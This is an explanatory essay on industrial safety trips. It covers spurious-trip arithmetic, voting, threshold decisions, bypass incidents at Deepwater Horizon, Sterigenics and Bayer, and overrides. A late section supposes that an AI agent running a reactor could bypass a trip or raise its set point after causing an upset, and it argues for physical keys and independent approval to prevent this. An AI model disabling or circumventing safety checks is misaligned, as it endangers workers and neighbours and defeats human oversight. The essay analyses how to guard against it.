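Designers can give a machine instructions only for situations they have thought of, and real accidents often involve something they missed. This is the obvious objection to letting a machine order an emergency shutdown on its own. We can use the nuclear industry's record to test each part of the case for allowing it.

**Speed.** On 25 February 1983, the automatic shutdown system at Salem Unit 1 in New Jersey failed, and an operator shut the reactor down by hand 30 seconds later. The NRC notes that the operators were fortunate because the reactor was at low power and they were already standing at the right control panel. The incident is therefore only weak evidence that people can generally respond in 30 seconds, though it is good evidence for keeping a manual button beside the automatic system.

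The NRC cites a later study of Westinghouse reactors that estimates how much the manual shutdown button helps. The chance that a shutdown fails when needed is about one in 48,000 without operators and one in 204,000 with them. This is a generous estimate of the operators' contribution, because it assumes that they act 99 percent of the time when a shutdown signal is present and half the time when it is not.

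Unfamiliar faults also make mistakes more likely. In 1991 a transformer failure at Nine Mile Point Unit 2 cut off power to instruments, including the display of control rod positions. The operators could not confirm that the rods had gone in, so they followed the procedure for a failed shutdown. As they lowered the pressure, they did not expect pumps to start pushing cold water into the reactor, though the procedure warned that adding water could cause a surge in power. The rods were in fact fully inserted, and the mistake did no harm. The incident supports the claim that people do badly early in a confusing emergency, but an automatic system connected to the same dead instruments would have had no better information.

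**Choosing the response in advance.** Browns Ferry's designers did not expect water to block the control rods. In the 1990s, fuel that companies kept in reactors for longer became distorted, and some rods went in slowly or stopped partway. The NRC says nobody had considered this when writing the 1984 rule. Boron would have worked in both cases because it absorbs neutrons whatever is blocking the rods. To choose it in advance, designers needed to foresee only that the reactor might keep running after a shutdown command.

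Engineers can choose a response to a signal in advance without predicting every cause, but only if that response is right for every cause that could produce the signal. The isolation condenser at Fukushima Unit 1 did not meet this condition, because its circuit could not distinguish a broken pipe from a flooded electrical room, and the two required different responses.

Unforeseen faults also make it hard to know how far to trust an automatic system. NRC gives two estimates for the shutdown systems of boiling-water reactors. Counting Browns Ferry as one failure in all the demands up to 1995 gives a chance of failure of about one in 8,000. Combining the failure rates of individual parts, using data from 1984 onwards, gives about one in 170,000. The second method leaves out Browns Ferry, which happened before 1984, and cannot include ways of failing that nobody has modelled. One event is not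 enough to show which estimate is right, but a designer who relied only on the lower one might decide that the plant did not need a backup.

The quench on the imaginary chemical reactor raises the same problem as the valves at Fukushima. A rising temperature could mean too much feed, a loss of cooling or a broken stirrer, and only the broken stirrer makes the quench doubtful. A trip based only on temperature would inject the liquid in every case. If the trip also used a reading from the stirrer, the engineers could specify a different response for a broken stirrer, provided they had anticipated the fault and the stirrer's sensor was working.

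## Spurious trips: shutdowns when nothing is wrong

A broken thermometer can shut down a reactor that is running normally. IEC 61511 requires companies to specify the highest acceptable rate of such spurious trips for each safety function. Ye (2020) notes in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* that the standard gives no formula for calculating the rate, and that engineers often ignore the requirement because the related standard IEC 61508 classes spurious trips as "safe failures".

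Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* distinguishes trips caused by faults inside the equipment from those caused by false demands, such as a flame detector responding to sunlight or to the real flame of a welder's torch. Some systems are also designed to trip when they detect their own faults, as Goteti's logic solver does when nobody repairs a faulty transmitter in time.

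A correct trip can also be unwelcome, which is a different problem. Three cases at the imaginary reactor show the difference:

| What happens | Kind of trip |
|---|---|
| A faulty transmitter reads 140 °C while the contents are at 110 °C, and the quench ruins the batch | Spurious |
| The reaction is running away, and the quench stops it but ruins the batch | Correct but unwelcome |
| The temperature really passes 135 °C but would have fallen again without help | Correct under the specification, unnecessary in hindsight |

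Lundteigen and Rausand define a spurious trip as one that occurs without a "specified process demand", so they would not count the last case as spurious. Anyone choosing a set point should still treat it as needless, because it ruined a batch without preventing anything.

A spurious trip can also happen without a broken part. When the power failed, the valve circuit on Fukushima's isolation condenser signaled the valves to close, as its designers intended, although no pipe had broken.

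### The arithmetic of voting

The approximation for the PFD of a single device extends to voting. If λD is one channel's rate of hidden dangerous failures, the chance that the channel has failed by time t after a test is about λD × t. Averaging over the test interval T gives the PFD:

- **1oo1:** The average is λD × T / 2, as for any single device.
- **1oo2:** Both channels must have failed, which has a chance of (λD × t)². The average is (λD × T)² / 3.
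- **2oo2:** One failed channel is enough to block the trip, so the chance is about 2 × λD × t. The average is λD × T.
- **2oo3:** Two channels must have failed, and there are three possible pairs. The chance is about 3 × (λD × t)², and the average is (λD × T)².

Let λS be the rate of safe failures, in which a channel signals a trip when nothing is wrong. Assume technicians notice the false signal at once and repair the channel in time r.

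- **1oo1:** Every false signal causes a trip, so the rate is λS.
- **1oo2:** A false signal from either channel causes a trip, so the rate is 2 × λS.
- **2oo2:** One channel gives a false signal at a rate of 2 × λS. The other must do the same before the repair is finished, which has a chance of λS × r. The rate is 2 × λS² × r.
- **2oo3:** Any of three channels can go first and either of the other two can follow, so the rate is 6 × λS² × r.

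Ye derives the same formulas. They are approximations that work when the time between failures is long compared with the time between tests and the time repairs take.

Suppose that each channel has 0.02 dangerous failures and 0.05 safe failures a year, with yearly tests and eight-hour repairs:

| Voting | PFD | Average time between spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 0.01 | 20 years |
| 1oo2 | 0.00013 | 10 years |
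| 2oo2 | 0.02 | 220,000 years |
| 2oo3 | 0.0004 | 73,000 years |

Compared with one channel, 1oo2 misses 1/75 as many demands but doubles the number of spurious trips. 2oo2 almost eliminates spurious trips but misses twice as many demands. 2oo3 seems to solve both problems but requires a third channel.

### What redundancy cannot buy

The figure of 73,000 years is not believable because it assumes that the channels fail for unrelated reasons, and real channels share power supplies, weather, manufacturers and maintenance crews. Engineers often allow for this with a factor called β (beta), the fraction of failures that affect every channel at once. These common-cause failures add β × λD × T / 2 to the PFD and β × λS to the rate of spurious trips, while the remaining failures are still treated as independent.

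With β at 5 percent for both kinds of failure, the results change as follows:

| Voting | PFD | Average time between spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 0.01 | 20 years |
| 1oo2 | 0.00062 | 10 years |
| 2oo2 | 0.02 | 400 years |
| 2oo3 | 0.00086 | 400 years |

The 2oo3 system now trips spuriously about 180 times as often as before. Common causes also account for four-fifths of the demands that 1oo2 misses. Adding another channel hardly helps, because a 1oo3 system would have a PFD of 0.0005 and would trip needlessly about every seven years.

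With β at 5 percent, adding identical channels can make either error at most 20 times rarer than with a single channel. Further improvement requires making the channels less alike, for example by measuring pressure as well as temperature. An AI agent that voted using the same sensors would be subject to the same limit.

Lundteigen and Rausand compare three published methods that treat common causes differently. One of them, the PDS method, doubles the common-cause term for 2oo3, which would mean a spurious trip every 200 years instead of every 400. They also warn against assuming the same β for spurious trips and failures to trip. A stuck actuator, for instance, can prevent a valve from closing but cannot make it close too early.

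These rates leave out false demands. If three flame detectors all respond to light from the same welding, 2oo3 voting will not prevent the trip. Voting among sensors also does not make the valve they trigger more reliable. In Goteti's example, the valve would still fail to act on one demand in 20.

### How likely must the hazard be?

How likely a hazard should be before it is worth acting depends on the harm each mistake would do. Voting rules don't settle this threshold. Let *p* be the chance that the hazard is real, C_F the harm of acting needlessly, and C_M the extra harm of failing to act when action is needed.

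- Acting costs C_F if the hazard is not real, so its average cost is (1 − *p*) × C_F.
- Not acting costs an extra C_M if the hazard is real, so its average cost is *p* × C_M.

Acting is better when *p* × C_M is greater than (1 − *p*) × C_F. Rearranging gives the threshold:

act when *p* > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

For the imaginary reactor, assume that stopping the feed costs £2,000, a batch is worth £50,000, and failing to take either action in a real upset costs an extra £1 million. As before, venting kills one neighbour on average and a runaway kills 20 people. C_M for venting is therefore 19 deaths, because venting kills one person even when it is necessary.

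| Action | C_F | C_M | Act if the chance of a real hazard is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the feed | £2,000 | £1 million | 0.2% |
| Inject the quench | £50,000 | £1 million | 4.8% |
| Vent the reactor | 1 death | 19 deaths | 5% |

The quench and the vent have almost the same threshold, even though a mistaken quench ruins a batch and a mistaken vent kills someone, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms. If the wind were blowing towards a school and venting would kill ten people, C_F and C_M would both be ten deaths and the threshold would rise to 50 percent.

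C_M also depends on how likely the action is to work. If the stirrer might be broken and the quench had only a 50 percent chance of stopping the reaction, C_M would fall to £500,000 and the threshold would rise to 9 percent.

The formula compares acting now with not acting at all, so it leaves out the option of a short delay to check.

A conventional trip does not estimate *p*. Engineers choose its set point, and a lower set point makes it act on weaker evidence of danger. An AI agent could estimate *p* for each upset, but the threshold would be only as useful as that estimate.

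### Why most trips can be false

Suppose the reactor has one real demand a century and one false trip a year. Over a century it trips about 101 times, and only one of those trips is real, so the chance that any given trip is real is about 1 percent.

Even good sensors can produce mostly false trips when real demands are rare. Statisticians call this the base-rate effect. A system with one false trip a year gives a false signal in only one hour out of 8,760, but most of its trips are false because real demands are even rarer.

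The value of such a system depends on what it does when it trips. If about 1 percent of trips are necessary, stopping the feed is worthwhile, because 100 needless stops cost £200,000 and the one necessary stop saves £1 million. An automatic quench with the same record would ruin £5 million of batches to save £1 million.

Voting can change this result. If real demands still come once a century and the false trips come only from the failures in the second voting table, the chance that a trip is real is:

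| Voting | Chance that a trip is real |
|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 17% |
| 1oo2 | 9% |
| 2oo2 or 2oo3 | 80% |

Further evidence also helps. Suppose a trip signal has a 1 percent chance of being real, and the operator checks a pressure gauge that reads high in 99 percent of real runaways and 1 percent of false alarms. A high reading raises the chance that the hazard is real from 1 percent to 50 percent. That is far above the threshold for the quench, though the alarm is still as likely to be false as real. The second reading adds much less if the gauge and the thermometer share a faulty power supply.

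### Restarts and lost trust

A plant that has tripped must start up again. Lundteigen and Rausand write that the drawbacks of spurious trips include a higher risk of accidents during start-up and extra stress on equipment. Ye adds that people have to investigate each trip and restart the process, which gives them more opportunities to make a mistake.

Counting these restarts can change which voting rule is safest. Assume that one restart in 1,000 causes an accident as serious as the one the trip should prevent, and that real demands come once a century. The first figure is invented, because the true one depends on the process. With common-cause failures included, the yearly chances are:

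| Voting | Accident from a missed demand | Accident from restarting after a spurious trip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| 1oo2 | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,400 |
| 2oo2 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 4,900 |
| 2oo3 | 1 in 116,000 | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 90,000 |

If we count only missed demands, 1oo2 is the safest arrangement, 16 times better than a single channel. When we add the risk of restarting after spurious trips, 1oo2 is only 1.4 times better than a single channel, and 2oo3 is the safest by a wide margin. Restarts after real trips would add about the same risk to every arrangement.

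A needless trip can itself be dangerous. Lundteigen and Rausand give two examples: an airbag that inflates while someone is driving, and a valve that closes without reason on the outlet of a separator, a vessel that splits oil, gas and water. Like "fail-safe", the term "safe failure" means safe only with respect to one named hazard.

Spurious trips also reduce trust. At a plant with one false trip a year and one real demand a century, an operator who works there for 40 years will see about 40 false trips and has a two-in-three chance of never seeing a real one. They have good reason to assume the next trip will be false too. Ye warns that people who have lost trust in a trip may switch it off, temporarily or permanently.

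### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025 the power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, more than 50 million people lost electricity, for up to 16 hours in parts of Spain. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts to investigate. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls it the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years and the first in which a chain of power plants disconnected as the voltage rose.

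Grid voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. A power plant that absorbs reactive power holds the voltage down. Plants have overvoltage protection, which disconnects them before high voltage damages their equipment. Disconnecting a plant that was absorbing reactive power raises the voltage for its neighbours.

Half an hour before the collapse, operators damped oscillations on the grid with measures that also raised the voltage. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 megawatts (MW) of wind and solar power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) lists two more large losses, 727 MW near Badajoz 19 seconds later and 928 MW across five provinces a second after that. The whole system was down by 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the Granada trip.

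*The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) gives the grid voltage just before the Granada trip as 417.9 kilovolts (kV), below the 435 kV limit in Spanish rules. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, therefore calls the disconnection incorrect in its report, *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025). The report adds that plants connected to the 400 kV grid must withstand 440 kV for at least an hour.

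However, the protection near Granada measured the voltage on the plants' side of the transformer, in the network that collected their power, rather than on the grid side. Red Eléctrica infers that the transformer was still adjusted for the low voltages of a few minutes earlier, so the voltage on the plants' side became too high while the grid voltage stayed within its limits. If so, the trip was correct for protecting the plants' equipment, even though grid conditions did not entitle the plants to disconnect.

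Red Eléctrica has an interest in blaming the generators. The electricity companies' association Aelec, quoted by the Energy Institute, blames Red Eléctrica for not providing enough voltage control. Red Eléctrica says the voltage at the first Badajoz trip was within limits, but Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the expert panel had a reading of 435.4 kV. The panel cautioned that the trip itself might have affected that reading.

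The panel's final findings support part of Red Eléctrica's case. ENTSO-E reports that many protection settings violated requirements or did not suit the grid. Power Magazine's account of the findings adds that some plants had limits set too low and that some disconnected without a delay to let a brief spike pass. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports at least ten trips that violated the requirements.

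But the rules themselves left little margin above the grid's permitted voltage. The grid could operate at up to 435 kV, and a plant had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on its age. A plant could therefore disconnect as soon as the voltage left the permitted range and still comply with the rules.

The needless trips were only one of several causes. Most wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, and some conventional plants absorbed less than the rules required. Operators had to switch on voltage-lowering equipment by hand, and 42 percent of its capacity was still disconnected at 12:32. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's conclusion that ineffective voltage control was the key phenomenon. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the generating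 companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, likewise treats overvoltage disconnections as symptoms of poor voltage control. The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

The formulas for spurious trips assume that a false trip at one plant does not affect another. In Spain, each disconnection raised the voltage elsewhere, so a needless trip at one plant could create a real need for another to trip. Once the grid passed 435 kV, a plant owner had good reason to disconnect, even though doing so made the blackout more likely. Automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers when generation falls short, then worked as designed, but Red Eléctrica notes that it raised the voltage further.

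The threshold formula helps explain why owners might choose settings that are bad for the grid. An owner who disconnects needlessly loses a little revenue, but staying connected too long may mean replacing a transformer, so a low threshold makes sense based on those costs alone. C_F should also include the cost of a possible blackout to everyone else, but the owner does not pay it.

According to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026), the panel wants grid operators to check the voltage limits and minimum delays in plants' protection settings. Albustami and Taha propose a method that calculates whether the next disconnection would push the voltage at other plants past their trip limits. In a simulated grid with 2,000 connection points, it flagged every event that caused further trips, and did so before the protection had time to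 act.

### A randomised trial of trip settings

Doctors have run something close to a randomized trial of trip settings in patients with implanted defibrillators, counting the deaths under each setting. Engineers cannot do this with chemical plants. Implanted defibrillators monitor the heartbeat and have trip authority. If the heart beats too fast for too long, they deliver rapid pacing or an electric shock. They are meant to stop dangerous rhythms that start in the heart's lower chambers. Treating a fast but less dangerous rhythm from the upper chambers is the equivalent of a spurious trip, which doctors call inappropriate therapy.

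Doctors used to set the devices to act quickly. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* explains that they thought low heart-rate limits and short delays were necessary to prevent sudden death, and accepted more false shocks in exchange. *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* recounts that an analysis of an earlier trial, MADIT II, then linked false shocks to a doubled risk of death. The analysis did not prove that the shocks raised the risk, because sicker patients might have received more of them.

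The MADIT-RIT trial, published in 2012, could test the settings directly because it assigned them at random. It enrolled 1,500 patients, with an average age of 63, who had received a defibrillator as a precaution. American College of Cardiology's *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality Through ICD Programming* (2012) describes the three groups:

| Group | Patients | When the device acted |
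|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 514 | After 2.5 seconds at 170–199 beats a minute, or 1 second at 200 or more |
| High-rate | 500 | After 2.5 seconds at 200 or more |
| Delayed | 486 | After 60 seconds at 170–199, or 12 seconds at 200–249 |

The high-rate group had a higher set point, and the delayed group had a longer wait. Healio (2012) gives the results as hazard ratios, which compare how often an event occurred over time in each of these groups with how often it did in the conventional group. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals.

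| Outcome | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|
| First inappropriate therapy | 0.21 (0.13–0.34) | 0.24 (0.15–0.40) |
| Death from any cause | 0.45 (0.24–0.85) | 0.56 (0.30–1.02) |

Both changes prevented more than three-quarters of the false treatments. The death rate was 55 percent lower in the high-rate group and 44 percent lower in the delayed group, though chance could explain the second difference because its confidence interval just includes 1. A device that waits too long could let a patient faint, but BMJ's *Novel ICD programming reduces mortality* (2013) reports no difference in fainting between the groups.

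Deaths from any cause are an especially useful measure here because they include both the harm of needless treatment and the harm of treating too late. The trial could not establish why fewer people died, though. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) notes that treatments for dangerous rhythms also fell, which suggests that many of the slower ones stop by themselves, like a reactor that passes 135 °C and then cools without help. The College also raised the possibility that pacing, like shocks, does harm, and said the results needed further study. A later analysis by Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues, *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT*, still described the cause of the lower death rate as incompletely evaluated.

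Other studies support the finding that devices can wait longer. In ADVANCE III, another randomised trial, one group's devices needed 30 fast intervals out of 40 between heartbeats before acting, instead of 18 out of 24. This is a kind of voting over time. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* reports that the longer count reduced false shocks without causing more fainting. PREPARE, a study that came before MADIT-RIT, had already found that less aggressive settings cut the share of patients who received a shock in the first year from 17 to 9 percent, according to *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?*

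*The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose devices acted only when the heart rate exceeded 220 beats a minute. About 2 percent a year received inappropriate therapy, and the researchers attributed no deaths to the settings. The registry had no comparison group, so it is weaker evidence than the randomised trials.

The results do not transfer directly to a chemical reactor. Waiting was safe for these patients partly because many of their fast rhythms ended without treatment. On the imaginary reactor, a 60-second delay at 135 °C would filter out brief sensor faults but use up one of the five minutes left before the runaway. The engineers could not extend the delay in the hope that the upset would end by itself, because at 160 °C the reaction is beyond recovery.

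## Switching protection off: bypasses and inhibits

People sometimes switch off a trip because it keeps shutting down a healthy plant, but technicians also have to switch off trips that work properly, for instance to test them. A bypass takes protective equipment out of the loop in advance. An inhibit automatically suspends a protective function while the plant is in a certain operating mode, such as startup.

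Plants use these words inconsistently. ONR warns its inspectors that one plant's "veto" may be another plant's "bypass" or "override". It suggests these meanings as an aid, without offering them as formal definitions:

| Term | Meaning | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | A temporary suspension, through purpose-built equipment, that allows planned work such as maintenance | One channel |
| Inhibit | An automatic suspension during normal operation that depends on the plant's state or mode | A complete safety function |
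| Bypass | A substitute signal route around an item of equipment, which is one way to apply a veto or an inhibit | One item of equipment |

A veto in this narrow sense replaces a channel's output with a fixed signal, usually one that means "no trip". Many plants would call this a bypass.

### Why plants need bypasses

To test the quench trip on the imaginary reactor, technicians feed in a false reading of 140 °C. Without a bypass, the test would ruin the batch. Repairs raise a similar problem, because disconnecting a faulty thermometer may count as a vote to trip.

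Some systems cannot start up without an inhibit. Suppose a trip closes the feed valve whenever the feed flow is too low, because low flow could mean a blocked pipe. The flow is zero before feeding begins, so the trip would keep the valve shut. An inhibit could disable this trip for the first 30 seconds of startup.

A bypassed trip cannot respond to a demand, so time in bypass adds to the PFD. If technicians test a single-channel trip *n* times a year and bypass it for *h* hours each time, then:

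average PFD ≈ λ / (2*n*) + *n* × *h* / 8,760

With 0.02 hidden dangerous failures a year and eight-hour tests, the results are:

| Tests | From hidden faults | From time in bypass | Total PFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 0.0100 | 0.0009 | 0.011 |
| Quarterly | 0.0025 | 0.0037 | 0.006 |
| Monthly | 0.0008 | 0.0110 | 0.012 |

Monthly testing is slightly worse than yearly testing here, even though it finds faults sooner. Companies can avoid this drawback by testing while the plant is stopped.

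The formula assumes that a demand is equally likely at any hour, which is a poor assumption for start-ups. If a plant spends 1 percent of its time starting up but half of its real demands occur then, a trip inhibited during every start-up will miss more than half of all demands. An inhibit should therefore cover only the signal that prevents the start, and only for as long as necessary.

### How to control a bypass

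ONR wants companies to build bypass switches into the system instead of using temporary wires, which are easy to leave behind. It suggests a different key for each function, so that nobody can disable the wrong one.

Each bypass should be as short as possible and have a maximum duration, which the equipment should enforce where practicable. If a trip with a PFD of 0.01 stays in bypass for a month, its average PFD for the year rises to about 0.09. A timer can restore protection while people are still working, so ONR asks companies to analyse what would happen if a bypass ended unexpectedly.

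Technicians should be able to bypass only one channel at a time, and even that can greatly reduce protection. On a 2oo3 system, fixing one channel at "no trip" leaves 2oo2 voting, in which both remaining channels must agree before the system trips. With the failure rates and common causes used earlier for voting, the PFD rises from 0.00086 to 0.02. Fixing the channel at "trip" instead leaves 1oo2 voting, with a PFD of 0.00062 and only about a one-in-11,000 chance of a spurious trip during an eight-hour repair. ONR rules out vetoes that require all the remaining channels to agree, so a plant with 2oo3 voting must either fix the channel at "trip" or install a fourth channel.

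Operators need an alert when a bypass starts or ends, and a continuing reminder on the display while it is active. ONR also suggests an independent check by a designated person who can stop the proposed bypass. HSE expects written procedures for authorising, recording, monitoring and reviewing bypasses, and for resetting the equipment afterwards.

The plant also needs substitute protection while the bypass lasts. HSE's guidance calls for operating restrictions during maintenance, which on the imaginary reactor could mean a slower feed. The company could also station an operator at a separate thermometer, ready to close the feed valve. If that operator fails one time in ten and the trip fails one time in 100, the substitute is ten times as likely to fail, which is another reason to keep the bypass short.

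### The general alarm on the Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon had sensors for fire, explosive gas and toxic gas that could set off a general alarm. In July 2010 Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told federal investigators that the alarm had been "inhibited". According to WBUR's *Worker* (2010), Williams said the sensors still monitored conditions but the sirens and lights had been disabled.

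Williams had discovered the setting about a year before the disaster. He was told that everyone "from the [offshore installation manager] down" wanted to avoid waking people at 3 a.m. for false alarms, according to Beahm on the legal website FindLaw. When Williams reported the problem, supervisors told him the orders were to leave the setting alone. During the emergency, the alarm did not sound automatically and workers had to use the loudspeakers, according to Fox News' *Rig worker*. Williams thought a fully working system would probably have sounded before the explosion.

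The rig's owner, Transocean, disputed this account. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled* reports that the company produced statements from crew members who had heard alarms, along with part of an April inspection report on the gas detectors. Transocean was facing lawsuits, so it had reason to defend the system. gCaptain's *Critical Alarms* makes the more technical defence that inhibiting the alarm stopped only the automatic response, and that the two people on watch on the bridge still received the warning.

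If gCaptain is right, the rig could still detect gas, but someone on the bridge had to warn the sleeping crew. This spared the crew false alarms but added a human step to every real emergency. Requiring two detectors to register gas before the alarm sounded might have reduced false alarms without adding that step. The testimony does not establish that an earlier alarm would have saved any of the 11 people who died.

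Although it was called an inhibit, the setting Williams described was closer to a veto without a time limit. It did not switch on and off with the rig's operating mode, as an inhibit in ONR's sense would.

### The skipped gas washes at Sterigenics

Sterigenics sterilised medical products in Ontario, California, using ethylene oxide, a gas that can explode at concentrations above 2.6 percent in air. At the end of each cycle a pump removed about 60 percent of the gas from the chamber, and "gas washes" removed most of the rest. An operator then opened the door a few inches, which automatically sent the remaining gas to a pollution-control device with an open flame.

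On 19 August 2004, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's *Sterigenics* (2006), technicians were testing an empty chamber after a fault. They had injected 125 pounds of gas and were eager to return the chamber to service, so they asked their supervisor for permission to skip the washes. They believed that washing only removed gas absorbed by the products, and the chamber contained no products. The supervisor agreed and gave a technician the password for changing the cycle.

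The chamber still held about 50 pounds of gas, the 40 percent that the pump normally left behind. Opening the door set off gas alarms in the building, but too late for anyone to shut down the flame. The gas ignited, the flame travelled back along the duct, and the chamber exploded. Flying glass injured four people in the control room, and the accident disrupted operations for nine months. Three to seven people normally worked near the chambers, but nobody was there at the time.

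The technicians needed a supervisor's password, but this check failed because the supervisor shared their mistake, much as a common cause can make two sensors fail. Senior engineers knew the washes were essential even in an empty chamber, but assumed the supervisor knew it too.

No instrument in the chamber measured the gas concentration, so nobody could check the supervisor's belief before acting on it. A hazard review in 1996 had recommended a gas monitor for the pollution-control device, but managers told CSB that accurate and safe technology did not exist. CSB's *Accident*, a summary of the case, recommends training everyone who has a password and installing real-time gas monitors connected to alarms or interlocks. An interlock blocks an action until certain conditions hold, so one connected to a gas monitor could have kept the door shut regardless of what the supervisor believed.

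### The cold vessel at Bayer CropScience

Bayer CropScience made the pesticide methomyl in Institute, West Virginia, and broke down the waste in a vessel of hot solvent. If the solvent was too cold, methomyl would accumulate and could later react all at once. An interlock therefore kept the feed valve shut until the solvent reached its minimum operating temperature of about 135 °C.

The heater could reach only about 130 °C. The CSB's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) found that some operators had become used to bypassing the interlock during start-ups. They opened the valve when the solvent was 5 to 10 degrees too cold, and heat from the reaction made up the difference. The bypass required a password that operators did not have, but supervisors commonly stayed logged in.

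On 28 August 2008 the plant was restarting with a new control system. The operators bypassed the temperature interlock again, but this time nobody had filled the vessel with hot solvent. Programmers had also left a second interlock in bypass, which was meant to block the feed unless liquid was circulating. The operators expected little methomyl so early in the start-up and did not review laboratory results that would have shown otherwise. Because of equipment faults elsewhere, the waste contained up to 40 percent methomyl, nearly twice the usual amount.

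That evening the vessel was at only 60 to 65 °C. The methomyl then began to react, and the temperature and pressure rose until the vessel exploded. The control room had sent two workers to investigate the pressure, and both died. Officials advised more than 40,000 residents to stay indoors.

The operators wanted an allowance of a few degrees, but the bypass removed the limit. If engineers had found 125 °C acceptable, lowering the set point would have allowed the usual start-up and still kept the valve shut that night. A better heater would have made that change unnecessary.

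The new control system displayed interlock status in colour, so making a bypass visible was not enough. A 2005 hazard review had assumed that the interlocks would stay on. Sterigenics made a similar assumption in its first review, in 1993, when it recorded "no effect" for a door opening with gas inside because it expected the automatic controls to prevent harm. According to CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2017), the board recommended that Bayer examine the risk of intentional bypassing in every hazard review.

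It is unclear how much Bayer's managers knew. According to the full report, management did not know that some operators bypassed critical interlocks. But in the press release, CSB (2011) quotes its investigations manager as saying that earlier bypasses happened "with managers' knowledge". Both statements could be true if supervisors knew and more senior managers did not. After a fatal explosion in the same unit in 1993, under a previous owner, investigators had already recommended revising the procedures for temporary bypasses during start-up.

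### Who should control the bypass?

One view is that people who gain from continued operation should not control bypasses. They see the cost of a stopped plant immediately, while the harm from missing protection is rare and may fall on someone else. At Bayer, stocks of methomyl were running low, and the CSB blamed the premature restart on pressure to resume production, although management had set no specific deadline.

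Experience can make this bias worse. If the imaginary reactor has one real demand a century, about one in 110,000 eight-hour bypasses will coincide with a demand. Someone who bypassed the trip 1,000 times would have a better than 99 percent chance of seeing no harm, and might reasonably come to think the practice was safe. Bayer's operators had also seen earlier start-ups end well.

Operators can reply that they are often the only people who know when a sensor is wrong or a limit is unworkable. Bayer's operators knew that the heater could not reach the required temperature, while the hazard reviewers apparently did not. If an outsider had refused every bypass, the operators could not have started the plant and would have had a strong reason to find a way around the rule. Outsiders may also be unavailable when the problem arises, and Bayer's technical adviser had gone home before the explosion.

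But the same operators misread other instruments that night. A steam gauge had a fault they were unfamiliar with, and it showed flow to the heater even though a closed valve was blocking the steam. The operator at the controls saw the temperature rising and thought the heater was working, but the methomyl had started to react.

The operators' knowledge is a good reason to let them request a bypass and explain the fault, but not to let them approve it. Someone who understands the hazard and is not responsible for production should make that decision. A second signature adds little protection without that understanding, as the supervisor's approval at Sterigenics showed. If nobody suitable is available, the plant can usually stay shut until someone is, although some production will be lost.

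### An AI agent with access to the bypass

An AI agent running the imaginary reactor could request a bypass, apply one or lift one. Letting it request bypasses is useful because it could spot a drifting thermometer by comparing it with the others and report the fault early. The person approving the request should have evidence that does not come through the agent, such as a technician's reading from a separate gauge. Otherwise the approval could fail the way the one at Sterigenics did.

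Applying a bypass is much more dangerous. An agent rewarded for production would have the same conflict of interest as a human operator. Even without that conflict, the trip would no longer be independent of the controller. ONR gives a safety system no credit if a single failure could both start the accident and disable the system, unless the company can show that the connection does no harm. An agent that misjudged the temperature might overfeed the reactor and then bypass the trip because of the same mistake. If the agent did this in one in ten of the upsets it caused, a trip with a PFD of 0.01 would fail in about 11 percent of them.

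People normally plan a bypass in advance, so the need for speed that justifies many automatic trips hardly applies here. The company can therefore use a physical key that the agent cannot turn. The company must also block changes that have the same effect as a bypass, such as raising the trip point from 135 °C to 500 °C. HSE similarly warns that remote diagnostic systems can affect safety functions by changing software or settings. Passwords offer little protection if the agent works through the same system and people leave accounts open, as they did at Bayer.

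Lifting a bypass can be dangerous even though it restores protection. If a technician is still feeding a false high temperature into the vent's trip, lifting the bypass could release toxic gas over the neighbours. ONR also notes that a maintenance veto may cut the electricity to protect the person doing the work, so ending it early could injure that person. The company could let the agent lift a bypass on the feed valve once the bypass's time limit expires, if nobody is working on the equipment, because a mistaken trip would lose only an hour's production. For the quench and the vent, a technician should first confirm that the work is finished and the test signals are gone.

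## Overriding an action that has started

An override is a manual act that prevents or stops an automatic action. People decide to use one during the event, rather than arranging it in advance as they would a bypass. ONR's definition limits overrides to specific circumstances, such as following an emergency procedure, and excludes routine maintenance and testing.

An operator considering an override may have only a few minutes to decide, amid many alarms and with only the readings that started the automatic action, whereas a manager approving a bypass has time to send a technician to look at the sensor. The operator may still be right to override, because the action could be spurious or a failure elsewhere in the plant could have made it dangerous.

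### Operators may start but not stop

Under Britain's 30-minute rule, operators may start a safety system early but should not be able to stop one that is working correctly. Deciding which actions are correct is difficult, and ONR uses the protection signal as the test. Operators should not be able to disable or weaken a working system while the signal that started it persists.

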